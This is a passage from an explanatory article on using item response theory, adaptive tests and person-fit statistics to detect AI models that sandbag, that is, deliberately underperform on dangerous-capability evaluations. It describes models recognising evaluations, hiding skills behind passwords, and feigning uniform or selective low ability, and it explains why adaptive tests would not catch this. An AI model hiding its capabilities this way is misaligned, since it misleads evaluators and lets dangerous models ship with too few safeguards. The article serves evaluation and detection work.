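# Adaptive testing and response-pattern checks for capabilities an AI model may be hiding

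## Background: hidden capabilities, item response theory and adaptive tests

Before releasing a new model, AI developers commonly run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. The results inform decisions about release and safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies and finds that most set thresholds of dangerous capability and check evaluation results against them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that its members' frameworks call for additional safeguards once a model is capable enough to enable serious harm.

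A result below the threshold also has consequences under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. If the model reaches none of the listed capability levels, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities" that the severe scenarios require. Google may run lighter tests on later versions, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the levels.

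All of this depends on reading a low score as a lack of ability. A model can get the same low score because it did not show what it can do, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, warn that it could lead evaluators to underestimate the harm a model could cause, and the developer to then deploy the model with too few safeguards.

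Underperformance can be deliberate without the model itself intending it. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance, which rules out accidents, but its examples include a company that instructs its model to do badly, or trains it to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. A company might do this to avoid regulation that restricts deployment. Taylor and colleagues add that careless training can produce hidden underperformance nobody wanted, for instance when a developer tries to delete a dangerous skill and only suppresses it. Someone reading the test result faces much the same problem in each case.

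A model that sandbags on its own initiative has to notice that it is being tested. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic has shown that frontier models can distinguish evaluations from real use with high reliability, and that some of them reason about how to respond strategically. This removes one reason to assume that no model could underperform on purpose in a real dangerous-capability evaluation, though it doesn't establish how often any model does.

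How a model spreads its underperformance over a test strongly affects what a statistician can detect. Uniform sandbagging covers every item, while selective sandbagging covers only some. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two selective forms: a targeted one, confined to a single topic, and a triggered one, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. The paper applies these terms to a wider class of behaviour, including a model acting more cautiously under test than it otherwise would. Suppose a biology test has 200 questions, 30 of them on virology. A uniform sandbagger lowers its performance on all 200 and may look like an ordinary weaker model. A selective one might do well on the other 170 but miss virology questions that models of similar overall ability nearly always get right.

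Evaluators can respond in two ways, which Taylor and colleagues keep separate. Elicitation means recovering the model's full performance, whatever was suppressing it, through better prompting, further training or other means. Detection means finding out whether the model is sandbagging. A useful detection check must also avoid flagging honest models. Its false-positive rate is the share of honest test-takers it wrongly flags.

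Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many modern exams, might help detect hidden capabilities by exposing improbable patterns of right and wrong answers. It can also be used to estimate ability from far fewer questions, but this doesn't in itself help with detection, because a short test can reproduce the score of a long one almost perfectly while both scores understate what the model can do.

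### Item response theory

A percentage score gives every question the same weight and depends on which questions the test includes. Item response theory (IRT), which psychometricians developed in the 1950s and 1960s, instead models the probability that a given test-taker answers a given question correctly. In IRT, a question or task is called an item, and in the simplest case it is scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

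The test-taker can be a person, an AI model, or a model together with the software that gives it tools and manages its work. Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* that an ability estimated from such a combined system belongs partly to the software.

IRT gives each test-taker an ability, written θ, and each item a difficulty, b, on the same scale. Nobody observes θ. The evaluator infers it from the answers. The one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also known as the Rasch model, makes the chance of success depend only on the gap between the two numbers:

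P = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 0.5. A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of passing it. The chance rises with ability, from near 0 to near 1.

Under the 1PL all items separate strong from weak test-takers equally well. Real items don't: some are ambiguous, or turn on a detail that has little to do with the skill. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) gives each item its own discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around the item's difficulty:

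P = σ(a(θ − b))

If a model with ability θ = 1.5 answers an item with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0.5, the gap between ability and difficulty is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and multiplying it by the discrimination gives 1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.223, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / 1.223, or about 0.82. A weaker model with θ = −0.5 is one unit below the difficulty, so its probability is about 0.18. If the item's discrimination were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.38, and a single answer would be much weaker evidence of which model gave it.

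Multiple-choice tests add a complication, because a test-taker who knows nothing will still get some items right. The three-parameter logistic model (3PL) handles this with a guessing parameter, c, below which the probability never falls:

P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

*Models*, a Stanford University textbook chapter on these formulas, suggests a c of around 0.25 for an item with four options. With c = 0.25, a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty, b, passes 62.5% of the time, so b is the point of even odds only when there is no guessing.

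Which version to use depends partly on the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted IRT models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The fitted discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the 1PL on all eight. Adding a guessing parameter helped on only one benchmark by one standard criterion and on none by a stricter one. But these benchmarks score written replies for refusal or truthfulness, so the models had no list of options to guess from. A multiple-choice test of, say, virology knowledge could easily need the guessing parameter.

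The choice between the 1PL and the 2PL also affects how a model's answers determine its score. Under the 1PL, the number of correct answers contains all the information in the data about θ, so two models that each get 12 of the same 20 items right receive the same ability estimate, even if they passed different items. Under the 2PL, each item is weighted by its discrimination, so the estimate also depends on which items a model passed. Neither estimate uses all the detail in the answers. Person-fit statistics use the rest by measuring how improbable the whole pattern of answers is.

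### Calibration

An evaluator has to estimate each item's a and b before using these formulas, a step called calibration. It starts with a table that has one row per test-taker, one column per item and a 0 or 1 in each cell. The evaluator then computes the item parameters that make the whole table most probable.

The abilities are also unknown. Estimating them together with the item parameters introduces bias, because each new test-taker adds another unknown θ and errors in the ability estimates affect the item estimates. Stanford University's *Learning*, another textbook chapter, explains that adding test-takers never removes this bias if the number of items stays fixed, though the bias is small on tests of more than about a hundred items. The usual remedy is marginal maximum likelihood, which treats abilities as draws from a bell curve and averages over them, leaving only the item parameters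 to estimate. A common algorithm alternates between two steps. First it works out how plausible each value of θ is for each test-taker under the current item parameters. Then it adjusts the item parameters to fit those plausible abilities. In the 1PL, this means moving each item's difficulty until the expected number of correct answers matches the observed number.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the zero by convention, often setting it at the calibration group's average and making one unit equal to that group's standard deviation. On that scale, a θ of 1 means one standard deviation above the group's average. A θ value does not by itself show how dangerous a model is, so a developer would still have to decide where on the scale a safety threshold lies.

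Calibration also needs many test-takers. Human testing programmes have thousands of examinees, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 language models, a large group for the field. They still found that estimates made without prior assumptions were unstable. For example, if an item happens to split the tested models perfectly, with every stronger model passing and every weaker one failing, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. To measure the problem, they split their models randomly into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked those items in the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards ordinary ones raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Even then, the items that look best are somewhat worse than they appear,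 and an efficient test will pick those items.

### Information and standard error

Some items say more about a given test-taker than others. If a model is almost certain to pass an item, watching it pass teaches the evaluator very little. Fisher information puts a number on this. In the 2PL, the information that one item gives about ability θ is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of a correct answer at that ability. The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when P = 0.5, which is where the item's difficulty equals the test-taker's ability. Discrimination enters as a square, so doubling it quadruples the information at that point.

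An item with a = 1.5 gives 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625 units of information when the model has a 50% chance of passing (P = 0.5), but only about 0.022 units when the chance is 99%. It would take about 25 items that easy to give as much information as one well-matched item.

If the answers are independent given ability, the information from separate items simply adds up. The standard error of the ability estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is approximately

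SE = 1 / √ΣI

Ten well-matched items with a = 1.5 provide 5.625 units of information, for a standard error of about 0.42. Forty provide 22.5 units, for a standard error of about 0.21, so halving the error takes four times as many items. An error of 0.42 is quite coarse, since the 95% interval for a model of average ability would run from roughly the 20th to the 80th percentile of the calibration group. With forty items it would run from about the 34th to the 66th.

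### The adaptive loop

A fixed test has to serve everybody, so most test-takers meet many items that are far too easy or too hard for them. An adaptive test picks each item in the light of the answers so far. The idea is old: Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, trace it to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905. Computers and IRT turned it into a routine calculation:

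1. Estimate the test-taker's ability from the answers so far, or start from the group average if there are none.
2. Choose the unused item with the most information at that estimate.
3. Give the item and score the answer.
4. Update the ability estimate.
5. Stop if a preset condition holds; otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose every item in the bank has a = 1.5 and the difficulties cover the whole scale. The test starts at θ = 0, with a prior that abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Without an assumption like this, a model that had passed every item so far would get an infinite estimate. The most informative first item has a difficulty of 0. The model passes it, and the estimate rises to about 0.49, so the next item has a difficulty of about 0.49. The model fails that one, and the estimate drops to about 0.13. After these two answers, the uncertainty has shrunk from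 1 to about 0.69. As the test goes on, the estimate moves in smaller steps, and the item difficulties settle around the level at which the model passes half the items.

An adaptive test's length depends on its stopping rule. Truong and Koyejo list several common rules, including a fixed number of items, a standard error of 0.3 or less, and a reliability of at least 0.95, which means the test has removed 95% of the initial variance in the ability estimate. With perfectly matched items of a = 1.5, the standard-error rule would stop the test after 20 items and the reliability rule after 34. Real tests need a few more because the first items are chosen while the ability estimate is still poor.

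Weiss and Şahin (2024), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, report that many studies of human testing over more than half a century have used adaptive tests to cut test length by at least 50% with no loss of precision. In their most striking example, an adaptive version of a 616-item psychiatric questionnaire on mood and anxiety used 30 items on average and cut the average session from 115 minutes to 22. Its results correlated at 0.93 with scores from all 616 items.

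An adaptive test needs a calibrated item bank before it can start. A developer with a new set of dangerous-capability tasks must first collect answers from a pilot group of models and pay for all those runs.

### What the method assumes

The formulas for ability, information and standard error rest on five assumptions:

- One ability drives the answers.
- Once that ability is given, the answer to one item has no bearing on the answer to another.
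- An item's difficulty and discrimination are the same for every test-taker.
- Ability stays fixed during the test.
- The test-taker tries.

The first four are ordinary modelling assumptions, and an evaluator can check them, at least roughly, against data from language models. The last is the one at issue in sandbagging, and test designers usually take it for granted. Truong and Koyejo, unusually, state it openly. They begin their account of efficient testing with the simplest setting, in which "the models respond honestly".

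An adaptive test runs the same way when a model doesn't try. A model with a true ability of 1.5 might answer every item as a model at −0.5 would. The test will then give it easier items and settle on an estimate near −0.5. After forty well-matched items, the standard error will be about 0.21, even though the estimate is two units too low. The standard error covers only the random variation in the model's answers, so a longer test would just estimate the feigned ability more precisely.

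## How many questions adaptive testing saves: replays of recorded benchmark answers

The evidence that adaptive tests work on language models comes mainly from replays. Researchers collect many models' answers to every item of a benchmark, calibrate the items on some of the models, and simulate a short adaptive test on each of the others. At each step the algorithm looks up the model's recorded answer instead of running the model again, so repeating the exercise with different splits of the models and different test lengths takes little compute.

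A replay can compare the short test with the full benchmark, measuring how close the two results are and how many items the short test skipped. It can also compare the short test with a random sample of the same items. The second comparison matters because benchmarks are repetitive, so a few items picked at random may also come close to the full result. Adaptive testing looks far more impressive when compared with the full benchmark than with the random sample.

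### Against the full benchmark

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used by far the largest group of models, more than 3,000 from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Its system, ATLAS, fits the 3PL to 90% of the models and tests the other 10%. Each test runs for at least 30 items, then stops once the standard error has fallen to a preset value or the test reaches 500 items.

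On HellaSwag, a commonsense-reasoning benchmark with 5,600 items, ATLAS used an average of 41 items, less than 1% of the total, at its strictest setting. Its ability estimates differed from the full-benchmark estimates by 0.157 on average, on a scale that runs from about −3 for the weakest models to about 3 for the strongest. When Li and colleagues converted the estimates into percentages of correct answers, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that gets 70% right from one that gets 80%.

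Ability and percentage correct are different quantities, though, and Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, warn that confusing them can easily lead to misreadings. In an example from Li and colleagues, two models each answered 83.3% of the items correctly on WinoGrande, another commonsense benchmark, but the one that did better on the hard items received an ability of 1.2 and the other received 0.6. How successful a replay looks can therefore depend on which quantity the short test is meant to reproduce.

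Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the broadest replay on safety benchmarks. They collected answers from 192 chat models, ranging from about 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. These included open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek and closed ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. The eight benchmarks had 5,255 items, and the researchers kept 5,067 after dropping unanswered items and those on which all the models agreed. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested the remaining quarter.

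On three of the eight benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to rank the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. Two of these benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, score whether a model refuses harmful requests. The third, OR-Bench-Hard, scores whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe this as a saving of 97 to 99%.

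The percentage of questions saved mostly reflects how long the benchmarks are. Any ten-item test, even one with items chosen at random, saves 97% of the questions on HarmBench, which had 296 usable items, and 99% on OR-Bench-Hard, which had 1,318.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) replayed six safety benchmarks and reports an even larger saving. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 adversarial prompts across 314 risk categories, six adaptively chosen prompts reached a rank correlation of 0.91, a saving of 99.9%.

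All these tests score each answer as right or wrong, or as safe or unsafe. Many tasks don't fit that scheme, because a summary or a translation can be partly good. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended the method to scores anywhere between 0 and 1. In their version the expected score μ follows the usual logistic curve, and the actual score scatters around it with variance

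k · μ(1 − μ)

where k is a noise level estimated from the calibration data. They choose items by the main term of the information, μ(1 − μ)/k, so they still favour items on which the model's expected score is near the middle of the range.

Their test compares several models at once and stops giving items to a model when its place in the ranking is clear. With 2% of the items, its rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.75 with those from the full evaluation. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about seven pairs in eight were in the right order. Of the pairs it ranked with confidence, 99% were correct. But it reported 51% of pairs as ties, compared with 26% in the full evaluation, so it often failed to separate models that the full evaluation could.

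### Against random items

The gain over random sampling is much smaller. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, on their three best benchmarks, ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18 to 34% lower error than ten random ones. At 25 items, the error was 4 to 21% lower. By 50 items, random sampling matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

The adaptive test did better on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. With 25 items, its error was 22% lower than that of a random sample, which needed roughly 55 items to reach the same error. Adaptive selection saved about half the items here, in line with what Weiss and Şahin report for human testing. Beyond 100 items, there was no clear difference between the two methods.

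The results for ATLAS are similar when measured in percentages of correct answers. Li and colleagues compared it with a random sample of 100 items. On HellaSwag, the average error was 2.0 points for ATLAS with 41 items and 2.4 for the random sample. On WinoGrande, it was 4.8 points for ATLAS with 70 items and 4.9 for the random sample. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the random sample was slightly better, at 2.1 points against 2.3 for ATLAS with 48 items. ATLAS did about as well with roughly half the questions, which is a useful saving but far less than 99%. It did better on the ability scale, where its error on HellaSwag was 35% below that of the random sample.

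Spagliardi and colleagues looked for the shortest adaptive test that reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark. The table shows what a random sample of the same length achieved.

| Benchmark | All items | Items in adaptive test | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
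| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection clearly helps on the first three benchmarks and makes little difference on HarmBench. On SafetyBench it does worse than random sampling, which reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

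Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that random items catch up because the adaptive test quickly uses up the few highly discriminating items, while a growing random sample starts to include them by chance. Random sampling also works quite well on its own. The standard error of a percentage estimated from n random items is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's true share of correct answers. For a model that gets 70% right, this is about 14 percentage points with ten items and 6.5 with fifty. If the models' scores differ by tens of points, fifty random items will put most of them in the right order.

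A random sample also needs no calibration, so inflated discrimination estimates can't distort it. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 29 models for SafetyBench and held out ten, so they calibrated more than 11,000 items on 19 models. With so few models, I expect that many of the items that seemed to discriminate well did so by chance, and this may be what went wrong.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, separate the effect of choosing items from the effect of scoring them with IRT. They calibrated on 102 models and then tested six others at 61 to 94 points during their training. In a departure from the usual replay, they judged a short test by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same capability.

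With ten random items and plain percentage scores, the predicted rank was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items with IRT reduced this to 14.1, and also choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. More than half the improvement therefore came from IRT scoring, which an evaluator can use without an adaptive test. With 500 items the three figures were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so adaptive selection reduced the error by only 0.1 places.

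Adaptive selection had a larger effect on how much results varied between successive training checkpoints. With 100 items, this variation measured 19.8 for plain percentages, 17.8 for random items scored with IRT and 6.1 for the adaptive test. The adaptive test also contained fewer mislabelled items, with an average of 0.01 in a 100-item test on MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, against 0.75 in a random sample. Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, so the algorithm rarely picks them.

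Balkır and colleagues also compared their adaptive test with a fixed short test, made up of the most discriminating items, at the same cost. The average τ was 0.75 for the adaptive test, 0.71 for the fixed test and 0.62 for random sampling. On model families absent from the calibration data, τ was 0.76 for the adaptive test and 0.63 for the fixed test, which ranked those models in roughly reverse order on TruthfulQA. This is probably the best argument for adaptive selection in dangerous-capability evaluations, where the model under test is usually new.

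### What carries over to dangerous capabilities

Most of these benchmarks measure general knowledge and reasoning, or safety behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. The exception is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology knowledge that correlates with the ability to help make a bioweapon. The adaptive test needed 78 of its 1,273 items to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, but 78 random items gave 0.86. With 234 items, the correlation was 0.92 for the adaptive test and 0.91 for random items.

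An evaluator can also use IRT to score a test without making the test adaptive. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate the hazardous chemical and biological knowledge of twelve commercial models from four-option questions. They chose IRT because it accounts for item difficulty and gives a standard error for every estimate, which makes the models easier to compare. They found that this knowledge rose within every model family over 41 months of releases.

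A limited search found no adaptive tests of cyber-attack or AI-research capabilities, though some may exist. There are several reasons to expect smaller savings for these capabilities than in the replays.

The tests that are easiest to shorten are already cheap. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 to run 29 models on all of SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, or about $3.50 per model for more than 12,700 questions. Few developers would take on extra statistical assumptions to save less than that. Savings matter more for long agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and for tests that human experts have to grade. The replays cover only single replies, and Spagliardi and colleagues leave agent tasks to future work.

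Collections of agent tasks are also often small. Suppose a developer has 40 cyber tasks, all with a discrimination of 1.5 and with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3. For a model with an ability of 0, the full set gives about 9.8 units of information and a standard error of 0.32. The 20 tasks closest to the model's ability give about 8.1 units and a standard error of 0.35. The developer could skip half the tasks and lose little precision, but skipping 97% would leave one task and an almost unknown ability. Even skipping half is optimistic, because the test has to estimate the model's ability before it can choose the best 20 tasks.

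Skipping those tasks might still save a lot of money. But in an adaptive test, the developer needs each result before choosing the next task, whereas a fixed set can run all at once. If each task takes five hours, the 40 tasks could finish in five hours on enough machines, while 20 tasks in sequence would take 100 hours. Giving tasks in small batches would shorten the wait, but the tasks would be less well chosen.

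Some tasks also cost more to run than others, but the standard rule picks the most informative item even if a slightly less informative one takes a tenth of the time. Balkır and colleagues account for the cost of running each model, but leave differences in cost between items to future work. Their method uses continuous scores, so it could suit agent tasks that give partial credit, though they tested it on summaries, translations, question answering and the detection of personal information.

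A cyber task may also draw on several skills. Ai2, where Hofmann and colleagues developed Fluid Benchmarking, has a follow-up called BenchMIRT that estimates several capabilities separately instead of just one. An evaluator might then see whether a model failed because it lacked programming skill or security knowledge, but would need enough tasks to estimate both.

#### The cost of calibration

The headline savings exclude the work of calibrating the items. Balkır and colleagues estimate that their method makes up for this work after roughly 70 model evaluations on a dataset. A leaderboard reaches that number quickly, but a developer who runs a private set of biology tasks on a few models a year may never reach it, and will probably rewrite the tasks long before then. Spagliardi and colleagues similarly say that running every item may be better for one-off evaluations or benchmarks with few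 items.

A developer might be able to skip most of the pilot runs by having a language model rate each item's difficulty. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that language models can now do this cheaply from the item itself, using a written rubric. But the ratings would have to be accurate for tasks that few models have ever completed, and those tasks have the least data to check the ratings against.

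Even a well-funded calibration measures difficulty poorly at the top of the scale. Hofmann and colleagues note that if no calibration model solved a group of items, those items all receive the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than all the calibration models will quickly reach them, and the test won't be able to tell the hard ones from the nearly impossible ones. A developer testing its most capable model yet faces this problem. Calibrating with more models like the new one would help, but only a handful may exist, and competitors own most of them.

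Li and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem. They calibrated ARC, a set of science exam questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At the strictest setting, the average error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, and the error in percentage correct rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points, so the calibration was less accurate but still usable. The later models were ordinary leaderboard models, though, and not necessarily stronger than every model in the calibration group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need fresh calibration.

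#### A threshold instead of a ranking

The replays mostly measure how well a short test reproduces scores or rankings, but a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know whether one model is above a threshold. A test could rank 50 models almost perfectly and still put that model on the wrong side of the threshold.

The mathematics is easy to adapt. Balkır and colleagues calculate the probability that model A is better than model B from their ability estimates and standard errors:

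P(A better than B) = Φ((θ_A − θ_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If we replace model B with a fixed threshold T, which has no error of its own, the formula becomes

P(model above threshold) = Φ((θ − T) / SE)

Suppose the threshold is 1 and a model's estimated ability is 0.7, with a standard error of 0.3. The estimate is one standard error below the threshold, so there is a 16% chance that the model's true ability is above it. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a standard error of about 0.18, which takes about 54 well-matched items with a discrimination of 1.5. For a model with an estimate of 0, five such items are enough to reach 5%.

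A test built this way would be very short for models far from the threshold and long for models close to it, so it would save the most questions on models that nobody was worried about. The 54 agent tasks needed for a close case may be more than the developer has.

### The recorded score may not be honest

These studies measure how few questions an adaptive test needs to reproduce a model's score on answers it has already given. Suppose a model could answer 80% of WMDP-Bio correctly but deliberately answers only 40% correctly. An adaptive test that recovers the 40% score from 78 items would count as a success. Spagliardi and colleagues score correct answers on this benchmark as unsafe, so underperforming would also move the model up their safety ranking.

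Balkır and colleagues state this limit explicitly. They aim to recover the full evaluation's ranking, and treat whether the benchmark reflects a model's true capabilities as a separate question. Hofmann and colleagues go a little further by checking against a second benchmark, but a model that hid the same ability on both benchmarks would pass. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues look for sandbagging with person-fit statistics and comparisons with a model's earlier results, rather than by checking whether a short test matches a long one.

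Stopping a test early makes the problem slightly worse. If a model with an ability above the threshold of 1 answered as if its ability were 0, the rule in the example could clear it after about five items.

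## How person-fit statistics score a pattern of answers

An ability estimate can't show that a model held back, so an evaluator who suspects selective sandbagging has to look at which items the model failed. Person-fit statistics measure how unusual those failures are.

### Guttman errors

The simplest person-fit statistic goes back to Louis Guttman in 1944. The items are ordered from easiest to hardest, and each is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In a perfect Guttman pattern, such as 11100, the test-taker passes every item up to some point and fails everything harder. A Guttman error is a pair of items in which the test-taker fails the easier one and passes the harder one.

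The pattern 00111 has six Guttman errors, because each of the two failed items is easier than all three passed items. That is the maximum for three passes out of five items. In general, the maximum is the number of passes times the number of failures, and dividing the count by this maximum gives a score from 0 to 1.

Honest test-takers also make Guttman errors, since in IRT even a strong test-taker sometimes fails an easy item. *Aberrant Response Patterns and Person-Fit Statistics*, a review with simulations, points out that a plain count ignores how bad each error is. Suppose a test-taker passes exactly one of two items under the 1PL. If the difficulties are 0 and 0.1, the passed item will be the harder one about 47.5% of the time, so the error is almost no evidence of an unusual pattern. If the difficulties are −2 and 2, this happens only 1.8% of the time.

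### The l_z statistic

Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced l_z in 1985 to take these probabilities into account. It starts from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern. Let X be the score on an item, p the probability of passing it at the test-taker's ability, and q = 1 − p. If the answers are independent given ability, the log-likelihood is

l = Σ [X · log p + (1 − X) · log q]

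This number isn't much use by itself. It falls as the test gets longer, because any particular pattern of 100 answers is less probable than any particular pattern of ten, and it also depends on ability. The remedy is to subtract the value expected from an honest test-taker, Σ [p · log p + q · log q]. Collecting terms leaves

W = Σ (X − p) · log(p/q)

The first factor is the difference between the actual answer and the expected one. The second is a weight, positive for items the test-taker should find easy and negative for items that should be hard. Failing an easy item or passing a hard one therefore lowers W. An item with p = 0.5 has a weight of zero, so it adds nothing to W whether the test-taker passes or fails. Because an adaptive test selects such items, it provides little information for l_z.

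Each answer has variance pq, so the variance of W is Σ pq · log²(p/q). Dividing W by its standard deviation gives

l_z = W / √(Σ pq · log²(p/q))

A large negative l_z means the pattern of answers is improbable. The textbook procedure assumes that l_z follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and flags any test-taker whose l_z is below −1.64 if the intended false-positive rate is 5%.

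### A five-item example

Suppose two test-takers answer five items with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Each passes three, but one passes the three easiest (11100) and the other the three hardest (00111). Because the discriminations are equal, the ability estimate depends only on the number of passes, so both get the same estimate. It is about 0.59, the θ at which the five probabilities of passing add up to 3.

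| Difficulty | p | log(p/q) | Contribution to W, 11100 | Contribution to W, 00111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.930 | 2.59 | 0.18 | −2.41 |
| −1 | 0.831 | 1.59 | 0.27 | −1.32 |
| 0 | 0.644 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.399 | −0.41 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.196 | −1.41 | 0.28 | −1.13 |
| Total | 3.000 | | 1.10 | −4.90 |

The variance of W is about 1.22, so its standard deviation is about 1.11. l_z is therefore 1.10 / 1.11, or about +1.0, for the first test-taker and −4.90 / 1.11, or about −4.4, for the second. Almost half of the second test-taker's total comes from failing the easiest item.

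Higher discrimination widens the gap between the two patterns' l_z values. *Aberrant Response Patterns and Person-Fit Statistics* uses the same item difficulties with a scaling constant equivalent to a discrimination of 1.7, and reports l_z values of 0.79 and −7.76. When items separate strong and weak test-takers more cleanly, an honest test-taker is less likely to fail the easy ones and pass the hard ones.

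Five items are far too few for real use, but with five we can list every possible pattern and check the bell curve against exact probabilities.

### Why the normal cutoffs fail

Ten patterns have exactly three passes. Under the 1PL, the relative probabilities of these patterns don't depend on ability. An honest test-taker who scores 3 will produce 11100 about 56% of the time and 00111 about once in 720 times. The second pattern is suspicious, but it is much more common than the roughly one in 200,000 that the bell curve gives for a value of −4.4 or lower.

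The usual l_z cutoffs also give the wrong false-positive rates. Among honest test-takers who score 3, the 1% cutoff flags 2.6% and the 5% cutoff flags 8.2%. The 10% cutoff also flags 8.2%, because no pattern with that score has an l_z between the 5% and 10% cutoffs.

One problem is that l_z is skewed on a short test. The best possible pattern in the example reaches only +1.0, while one failure on a very easy item can lower l_z a lot. The skew shrinks as the test gets longer because each item has less effect on l_z.

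Using an estimated ability causes a different error. The estimate is the θ that makes the observed answers most probable, so the answers look less surprising than they would at the true ability, and l_z varies less than the bell curve implies. A longer test doesn't fix this. Albers, Meijer and Tendeiro (2016), in *Derivation and Applicability of Asymptotic Results for Multiple Subtests Person-Fit Statistics*, simulated honest test-takers with a single ability on tests of 40 to 400 items. The standard deviation of l_z was 0.85 on the shortest test and 0.87 on the longest. With a spread that narrow and no skew, a cutoff meant to flag 5% of honest test-takers would flag about 3%.

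The two errors have opposite effects. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024) explain in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* that l_z therefore tends to flag too many honest test-takers at very strict cutoffs and too few at lenient ones. In their simulations with 12, 36 and 72 items, it flagged too few throughout. A check that flags fewer honest test-takers than intended also misses more of the dishonest ones.

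A single adjusted cutoff won't work at every ability level either. Molenaar and Hoijtink showed in *The many null distributions of person fit indices* (1990) that the distribution of a person-fit statistic among honest test-takers varies considerably with ability. An l_z of −1.5 might be common for a middling model but rare for a very strong one.

### Corrections

Tom Snijders worked out in 2001 how to correct for the estimated ability, and the corrected statistic is known as l_z*. His derivation is fairly involved, but Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, reaches the same result by a shorter route. In place of the ordinary variance of W, l_z* uses approximately

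Σ pq · log²(p/q) − Var(θ̂) · (Σ p′ · log(p/q))²

Here Var(θ̂) is the squared standard error of the ability estimate, and p′ is the slope of an item's probability curve at that ability, which is apq in the 2PL. The second term is the amount by which estimating ability reduces the variance. In the five-item example it is only 0.05, because the difficulties are spread fairly evenly around the estimated ability. The reduction in Sinharay's formula is larger for test-takers far from the middle of the scale, because their abilities are harder to estimate and most of the weights have the same sign.

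In the simulations by Albers and colleagues, the correction raised the standard deviation to between 1.00 and 1.04, close to the intended 1. But it does not correct the skew. For the pattern 00111, l_z* is −4.5, slightly more extreme than l_z, and the bell curve now gives a probability of about one in 300,000, although the exact probability is still one in 720.

Molenaar and Hoijtink had already proposed a correction for skew. One of their two methods replaces l_z with

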